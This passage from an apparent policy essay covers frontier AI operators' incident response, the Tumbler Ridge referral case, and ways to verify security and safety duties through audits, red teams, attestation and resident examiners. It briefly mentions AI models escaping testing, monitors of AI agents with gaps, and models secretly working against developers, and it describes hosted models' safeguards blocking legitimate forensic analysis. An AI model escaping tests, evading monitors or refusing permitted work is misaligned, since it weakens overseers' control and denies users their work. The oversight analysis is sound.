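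Companies still have reasons not to disclose incidents, since a rival may use the news to win customers and a plaintiff's lawyer may ask for the messages. When KQED wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes from testing, but others may have had them too. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, says the state will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. A confidential channel with a low reporting threshold would help, because a regulator could spot a pattern across companies that would never tell one another about their incidents.

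Operators can also help victims directly. When Hugging Face tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through its programme for trusted cyber users. Companies that might need such access should apply before an incident, and operators should have a quick way to grant it to victims who did not apply in advance.

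### When a customer has done harm or is about to

If the danger comes from a customer, the operator starts by restricting the account. For a fraudster or hacker, this usually means a full block. The decision is harder when someone describes plans to hurt people, because after a ban the operator can no longer see what that person intends. The operator should save the conversations before they are due to be deleted and, where possible, show the user how to reach a crisis line.

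Staff then look for linked accounts, using the payment and network data that monitoring already collects. They should repeat the search later, since a banned user may come back under another name.

The next decision is whom to tell. A company under attack by a hacker needs to know within hours, and the operator may be the only one who can warn it. If a swindler has sent letters to pensioners, their bank can often stop the payments faster than the police can. When a user threatens violence, the operator has to weigh the danger against the user's privacy, usually without knowing whether the threat is real. It should have trained people available at all times to make that decision, and a list of police contacts in the countries it serves.

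Finally, engineers repair the safeguard that failed. They add the harmful conversation to their tests and check whether anyone else bypassed it the same way. If they can't repair the safeguard quickly, they can block the topic or switch off a feature, which disrupts customers less than withdrawing the whole model.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

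According to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged conversations in which the user described scenarios of gun violence. Drawing on press reports, the US law firm Edelson writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it.

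OpenAI confirmed that it had considered referring the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). At the time, the company made referrals only when it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it said it had seen no credible or imminent planning. It contacted the RCMP after the shooting, as the RCMP confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

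CIPPIC reports that she continued to use ChatGPT through other accounts after the ban. If OpenAI had connected those accounts to the banned one, it might have had a chance to reconsider.

Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its threshold for referring users. It can now refer a user who hasn't named a target, a method and a time, and it said it would refer this account if it found it today.

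Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. It might have changed little, since local police already knew the attacker. According to Israel National News, they had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. But OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios and the police knew about the guns, and those facts were more alarming together than either was alone. The word "imminent" was a poor fit for this situation because OpenAI had to judge how close an attack was without the information the police had.

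### Should operators have to report dangerous users?

The case for requiring companies to report threats is that they shouldn't be free to keep quiet when their own staff fear that someone will be killed. Some others already have similar legal duties. In *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which a patient told his therapist he planned to kill a student and later did, California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients seriously threaten. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. It isn't settled whether this rule covers chatbots.

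The main objection to reporting users to the police is the number of false reports. Most people who write about shootings are novelists, gamers or unhappy teenagers. Suppose an operator's reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts a year, ten of which belong to people who will go on to attack someone. With a strict threshold, the operator reports 200 accounts, including four of those ten, and with a loose one it reports all 10,000. If police prevent three in ten of the attacks they hear about, the strict threshold prevents 1.2 attacks a year and the loose one prevents 3.

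The loose rule therefore produces about 5,400 extra reports for each additional attack it prevents. If each report takes eight hours of police time, the extra work would occupy about 45 full-time officers. Many people would accept that extra work to prevent nearly two more attacks a year. Judging by these invented figures, police time is probably not the strongest argument against a duty.

The effect on the people reported is more serious. In a statement to the *Globe and Mail*, quoted by Edelson, OpenAI argued that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Edelson has been pressing OpenAI over the case and quotes the remark critically, but the concern is reasonable because an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can end badly. In a country that treats dissent as a security threat, a broad duty to report would also give the police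 a stream of private political conversations.

Some users would also stop confiding in the model for fear of the police. Suppose conversations with it persuade 20 people a year not to attack anyone. If a tenth of them stayed away, two more attacks would follow, and the benefit of the loose threshold would disappear. Nobody has good evidence on how often a chatbot calms someone down or makes matters worse. Operators are better placed than anyone to study this, and the findings could settle whether the loose threshold does more good than harm.

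A poorly designed reporting duty can also give companies bad incentives. A company that is penalized for missing an attacker but not for reporting a harmless user will report almost everyone. If a company only has to report what its staff notice, it can save itself trouble by having fewer staff look.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this. It would apply when trained reviewers conclude that a user poses a credible risk of serious violence, whether or not an attack seems imminent. The operator would report the user to a specialist unit that can check police records, such as past removals of firearms, before sending anyone to the user's home. The law would penalise an operator for having no proper review process or for ignoring its reviewers' conclusions, but not for an honest mistake. Operators would publish how many users they report each year, and the unit would publish how many of those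 reports led to any action, so that legislators could adjust the threshold if it proved wrong.

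## Checking that an operator meets its duties

A regulator, a business customer or a court may have to judge whether an operator meets its duties, but the operator holds nearly all the evidence. Suppose, for example, that an operator has promised that two people will approve every copy of its model's weights. An outsider can read the promise, compare the approval records with the logs, hire someone to try copying the weights with only one approval, or place an inspector in the company for years. Stronger evidence generally costs more and requires giving outsiders deeper access.

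### Statements and certificates

The operator's own statement is the weakest evidence of compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers security, incident response, advice from outside experts and reviews of the framework itself. Anyone can read such a document without access to the company, but it leaves out whatever its writers don't know or would rather not mention. A company can also protect itself with vague wording. "We restrict access to model weights" is true whether 20 or 2,000 people have access. A precise statement is much more useful, because other people can check it and a court can penalise the company if it is false.

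A company can check its own statement through internal audit, in which employees review their colleagues' work and usually report to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that this kind of oversight has received comparatively little attention. Internal auditors can examine secret material without the company having to show it to outsiders. But managers can ignore findings they dislike, and the public may never hear of them.

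General security certificates require an outside auditor. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls, and the stricter version covers several months. For ISO 27001, a certification body checks that the company has a working system for managing security risks. In both cases the auditors read policies, interview staff and sample records.

The company largely decides which systems a certificate covers. An operator could earn one for its customer database and leave out the machines that hold its model weights, so anyone who receives a certificate should read its scope. Neither standard specifies which attackers the controls must stop, so a certificate doesn't show whether they would stop a criminal gang, let alone a state.

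Firms that sell certificates have an interest in making them sound conclusive. HITRUST's *Understanding California's SB 53 Law for AI Governance and Compliance* offers the firm's AI security certification as help with the law and advertises a "99.41% breach-free rate" among certified environments. That figure means little without the rate for similar uncertified companies. If 99% of those also avoided a breach, the certificate would explain very little of the result. Even a fair comparison might not apply to an AI operator, because few ordinary companies hold a file that a foreign intelligence agency would spend $10 million to steal.

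### Audits against the operator's own framework

An audit against the operator's published safety framework is more specific. An outside firm looks for proof that the company keeps each promise in the framework, which requires access to internal documents, staff and unredacted records. To check the promise about two approvals, the auditor could compare the approval records with the storage system's own log. If the log shows 412 copies and the company has approvals for 409, it has to explain the other three. Software can compare every entry, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on a sample.

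The audit would miss a copy that someone made outside the logged system. It would also pass a company that promises too little in its framework, since the auditor checks whether the company keeps its promises and may have no mandate to judge whether they are enough. An operator can game the audit by limiting its scope, tidying up before an announced visit or choosing a lenient auditor. Auditors can prevent some of this by deciding for themselves when to visit and which records to check.

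### Hired attackers

A red team of security specialists can try to break into the operator's sites and networks. It might enter a data centre with a forged badge, trick an engineer into revealing a password, or move from the office network towards the model weights. The team needs the operator's permission but little inside information, and ideally only a few managers know about the test.

If the test team gets in, the operator has a weakness, whatever is in its documents. A failed attempt proves much less, because a real attacker may put in far more work. Six testers working for a month do six person-months of work, while the state operation in RAND's fourth category has 100 specialists working for a year, which is 200 times as much. The testers can narrow this gap by starting with an ordinary employee's login, which a real attacker might need months to get.

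Operators can make red-team tests too easy by forbidding testers to deceive staff, putting the most sensitive building off limits or warning the guards. A red-team report should therefore state what the testers were not allowed to do, how long they had and who knew they were coming.

To test the safeguards against misuse, government institutes, private evaluators and paid volunteers send the model harmful requests and try to get it to comply. They need accounts that the operator won't ban after the first attempt, and sometimes versions of the service with one safeguard switched off, so they can tell which safeguard blocked a request. Tests from these protected accounts don't show how well the bans work. The results also apply only to the version and platform tested, so testers who use the developer's own API may learn little about the same model hosted by a cloud company.

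An operator could cheat by recognising the testers' accounts and applying stricter filters to them. It could also train its classifiers on the testers' questions, which would raise its score much more than it would improve protection. Testers can guard against both by buying some ordinary accounts, writing new questions and repeating part of the test without notice.

### Attestation as evidence

In attestation, a chip signs a statement of the software it is running, which lets an outsider check the machine remotely. The outsider needs the chip maker's public key, a list of approved software and a way to confirm that each approved program matches code that experts have reviewed. Apple publishes the software for its Private Cloud Compute service so that researchers can examine it, and users' devices send data only to servers that can show they are running published software.

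Hardware attestation is better evidence than an auditor's visit on the narrow question of which software a server is running. An administrator may be able to alter a log, but can't forge the chip's signature without breaking the hardware's security. A regulator could use attestation to check every few minutes that every server runs the output classifier.

Attestation can't show that the approved software is free of flaws, and it doesn't cover machines that never report. An operator could run 10,000 attested servers and keep another copy of the weights on an unattested one. Someone therefore has to compare the attested machines with purchase records and walk through the building. A dishonest operator might also resend a statement signed before it changed the software. The usual defence is to send the chip a new random number each time and require the chip to include that number in its signed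 reply.

### Examiners who stay

Government examiners based at the company could see the most, because they would watch it work for years. *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a team of 10 to 12 federal examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, who are stationed at a company called Unicorn AI. They read the company's test results, red-team reports and records of who raised which concern with whom. After two years they know which tests are rigorous, and they ask why if a test that used to take six weeks takes two.

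In the story, resident examiners inspect the company, Unicorn, while specialists from a national laboratory test its model. The specialists have 30 days to examine a version that has no safeguards yet, using tests Unicorn has never seen. They get further on hacking tasks than the company's own testers did, which puts the model over a threshold in Unicorn's own framework. The company then has to halt internal use of the model until it adds safeguards. The resident examiners also write their own estimate of how much research Unicorn has automated, to compare with the company's quarterly figure.

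This is fiction written to promote a policy, so it shows how examiners could work but provides no evidence that they would work that way in practice. Real examiners might miss a conversation that staff deliberately kept out of writing, or work at the wrong site. They might also grow too friendly with the staff or hope for a job at the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and moves them after at most seven years for this reason.

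During the OpenAI incident of summer 2026, an examiner in the building on 27 June could have asked who had decided that the hacking test didn't need to stop, and whether that person had the authority. It is much less certain that the examiner would have understood the danger any sooner than OpenAI's own staff.

### Matching the evidence to the duty

Inspection can show that a control exists. If people will try to defeat the control, the regulator also needs a test in which someone tries to defeat it.

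| Duty | What inspection can settle | What only an attempt can settle | Best combination of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site security | Walls, doors, guard rotas, the measured strength of shielding | Whether guards notice and stop an intruder in time | Site inspection and staged break-ins |
| Access control | Who has which permissions; whether each logged copy had two approvals | Whether someone can get round the permissions | Full comparison of logs, network red-teaming, attestation |
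| Monitoring | What the operator logs, for how long, and how many reviewers it employs | How much misuse the operator catches, and how quickly | Planted cases from ordinary-looking accounts |
| Blocking | Whether the classifiers run on every route to the model; how many harmless requests they refuse | How much skilled work it takes to get through | Outside tests of safeguards, with attestation of the classifiers |
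| Incident response | Whether the operator has a plan, people on call and a list of every copy of the model | Whether staff contain an incident within hours | Unannounced drills and a review of past incidents |

A drill can reveal faults in an incident plan that an inspector would miss by reading it. The drill might begin with a call at 3 am on a Sunday, reporting that a machine holding the model's weights is sending out unusual traffic. The inspector then times how long the company takes to disconnect the machine. If the engineer on call spends two hours looking for someone with the authority to approve this, the plan has failed.

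Monitoring should be tested in the same way. METR tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents and found gaps (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026). Even a small test can show a regulator whether a monitoring system works moderately well or hardly at all. In the earlier example, the monitoring team caught 60 of 100 planted frauds, so the true detection rate for frauds of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%.

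### What 300 failed attacks prove

A small test provides much less information about blocking, where the acceptable failure rate is close to zero. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get harmful help, and the safeguard blocks them all. If it let through 1% of such attempts, the chance of blocking all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out only success rates above about 1%. When every attempt is blocked, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this limit.

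The last column of the table assumes a service with ten million users, of whom one in 1,000 makes one serious attempt at misuse each year. That gives 10,000 attempts.

| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still plausible | Successful misuses a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

A test with no successes in 300 attempts is thus compatible with 100 successful misuses a year. For attempted fraud, a regulator might accept that rate if the operator also finds and bans offenders quickly. For help with a biological weapon it wouldn't, and showing that a system meets the earlier example's limit of one success in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts with no successes. If testers succeeded once, they would need about 474,000 attempts in total to support the same limit. Anthropic's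 newest classifier system had one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about one in 42,000, even if all the requests were independent.

The 300 attempts were almost certainly not independent, because testers try the same idea in many wordings, which tend to succeed or fail together. If the attempts were ten techniques with 30 wordings each, and every wording of a technique gave the same result, the test would contain only ten independent attempts, and success rates of up to 26% would remain plausible. A test report should therefore state the number of different techniques and testers as well as the number of requests.

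Adding more test attempts doesn't solve the problem of attackers who adapt. The calculation assumes that future attempts will resemble those in the test, but attackers can study how a safeguard is tested and change their techniques. Suppose one technique in 10,000 gets past a safeguard. A test of 300 techniques has a 97% chance of missing it, but an attacker with an automated tool can keep searching until he finds it, then sell it to 1,000 people. Nearly all of their attempts will succeed, so the rate measured in the test will no longer predict how often attacks succeed.

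A more useful measure is how much skilled work the first successful attack takes. The testers should be free to learn from each failure and should report their hours, expertise and tools. By the same arithmetic, if five expert teams each work for 200 hours and all fail, up to 45% of equally good teams might still succeed. The operator therefore has to repeat the tests, particularly after changing the model, and show how quickly it notices a successful attack and fixes the weakness.

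An auditor can reliably estimate how often a system refuses harmless requests by drawing a few thousand of them at random. This works because customers with innocent questions don't try to set off the filter.

### How nuclear plants test their guards

US nuclear power plants have to prove that their physical security can stop the attackers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in a document called the design basis threat. The public version includes vehicle bombs, cyberattacks and a well-armed group with inside help, but the number of attackers and their weapons are secret. At least once every three years, a mock attack force with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach and simulate destroying enough equipment to damage the reactor. NRC inspectors watch, and the plant has to correct any weakness the exercise exposes.

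In the 1990s, mock attackers found significant weaknesses at almost half the plants they tested, even though every plant tested had an approved security plan.

The exercises also show how companies can undermine a test. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired Wackenhut, a security firm that guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants, to supply the mock attackers. The firm would often be testing its own guards. That year, the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that two Wackenhut guards at a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had seen computer simulations of the mock attacks before a 2003 exercise.

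A regulator could use RAND's security levels to define the attacker that an AI operator is tested against. An SL4 operation costs the attacker up to $10 million, and developing a leading model can cost hundreds of millions, so a large operator could afford a fairly realistic exercise at that level. Nobody could reasonably stage an SL5 operation, with 1,000 specialists and $1 billion, so the regulator would have to rely on an analysis of the design and on tests of individual parts, with the testers starting from a position a state might have reached.

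The comparison with nuclear plants has limits. A mock assault on a reactor is over quickly, while a thief may spend months inside a network. New hacking techniques also appear much faster than new ways to storm a building, so a test of an operator's network would be out of date long before the next one three years later. NRC rules don't require a plant to defend itself against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, so a duty on AI companies to withstand a leading state goes further than the law does for nuclear plants.

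### What the rules required in 2026

Illinois' law goes furthest of the US state laws on frontier AI because it will require yearly independent audits from 2028. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must have suitable experience, receive all necessary materials and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The results must be public, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), so a customer who distrusts an audit can't sue under it.

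The EU code has no equivalent yearly audit of the whole company. Companies that sign it agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions, such as when a company searches for evaluators and can't find any. The companies also review their own frameworks at least once a year. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

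California started with disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state before it passed SB 53, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. According to Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), the law applies this idea by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. Carnegie concludes that California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to do the checking.

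California has begun to set up a system of outside audits for AI. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject, CIO Dive reports. Senate Bill 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A California Assembly analysis of SB 813 describes the verification organisations as auditors with proven expertise in judging whether a system substantially exceeds the minimum requirements. That expertise could eventually help in checking whether an operator meets a "highest achievable" duty, which requires more than the minimum.

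Congress has considered a similar approach in the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026. The federal government would license verification organisations, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The largest developers would have to hire one for ongoing assessment and give it unredacted access. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, explains that the next-largest group of developers would need only a yearly audit. The threshold for this second group would be $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

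For now, the federal government's testing of new models is voluntary. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not published the framework it completed in August. Without the framework, outsiders will find it hard to assess a company's claim that its model passed.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Brundage and colleagues argue that even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who make extensive use of non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to rate the strength of an audit, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous checking meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

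AVERI's levels measure how sure an outsider can be, while RAND's measure how strong the protection is. An operator could have SL4 protection with only AAL-1 evidence for it, or SL2 protection with thorough evidence. If a duty specified a level on each scale, an operator could not use a claim about one to satisfy the other.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies also committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. It recommends that they first examine how companies monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally, and whether the models behave as intended. These commitments are not yet law, and a company could presumably withdraw the access.

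*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, from November 2026, would make access compulsory by placing federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to buildings and models and would check protection against theft and misuse, but would have no role in content moderation or business decisions. The proposal compares them to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. It names no author, so it is difficult to tell whose interests it might serve.

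Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also wants to begin with government examiners. Private verifiers would assist them only once there is a strong market that can "resist capture", meaning that companies can't sway the verifiers in their own favor. Illinois instead relies on private auditors from the start.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

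AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a lower standard. Under it, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. These rules are sensible, but they still let a company choose its evaluator and replace one that criticizes it when the contract ends. A regulator could remove that choice by assigning licensed auditors and paying them from a fund that all operators pay into.

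Some people who recommend more auditing could profit from it. Gekker and colleagues report that experts ranked audit protocols seventh in importance among improvements to AI security, and specifications for top-level red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness. They disclose that staff at Irregular, which has a commercial interest in these recommendations, helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for several evaluation organisations at every leading company, which would create work for such organisations.

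People also move between the two sides. One writer of Carnegie's report on California's law has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that the recommendations are wrong. The same expertise is useful to companies, governments and evaluators, and a rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave few people to do the work. A waiting period before an auditor may join a company she has audited would be more practical.

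### Secrets and inspectors

Each inspector is one more person whom a spy could bribe or hack. In the earlier example, 30 people could each copy the weights, and there was a 26% chance that at least one was dishonest or had lost control of a login. Adding twelve inspectors with the same access would raise that to 34%. But inspectors don't need to be able to copy the weights. They can read settings and logs on the company's own computers and watch an employee run a test. GovAI argues that working inside the company allows deeper access under stronger security controls, which seems right if the alternative is to send sensitive files to an outside office.

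The audit report is also a security risk, because a thief could use it to find weaknesses. The regulator should get the full report, while the public version gives the scope, the methods, the overall result and the number of serious problems still unresolved. The regulator should decide what to leave out of the public version, so that a company can't hide embarrassing findings by citing security.

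### Too few people, and compliance on paper

In *The Frontier Scenario*, Unicorn is the twelfth company under federal oversight. If each company had a resident team of 10 to 12 examiners, the regulator would need 120 to 144 of them, besides the specialists who test the models. That is a small number for a government, but the companies want to hire the same people and can usually pay more. The experts' interest in protocols and specifications also suggests that a new auditor would have few established methods to follow. A regulator could save effort by using software to compare logs and reserving its specialists for staged attacks on the operators of the most capable models.

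When expertise is scarce, companies are more likely to comply only on paper. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework, based mainly on the EU code, with example wording and blanks to fill in. METR says it doesn't consider the sample state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. Yet a company could complete it in a few days, and an auditor who checked only for the required headings would find nothing missing.

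Some people would rather wait before adding detailed requirements. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A fixed checklist could make companies spend money on outdated threats. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, authorities may enforce a transparency law only in fairly egregious cases. An attorney general can't easily discover that a company is skipping its second approval if nobody outside the company sees the records.

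Checking specific claims avoids much of this conflict, because the company can change its methods as long as it updates its claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove what developers say about their own safety. Apollo, which also offers a monitoring product, designed the method for the risk that a model secretly works against its developer. The method would also suit security duties. An operator might claim that no single person can copy the weights, that its staff can disconnect any machine within 15 minutes, and that its monitoring catches most planted frauds within a day. An evaluator could test all three claims within a few weeks.

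Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. A regulator can look for the last problem by asking each operator what it changed after its previous audit.
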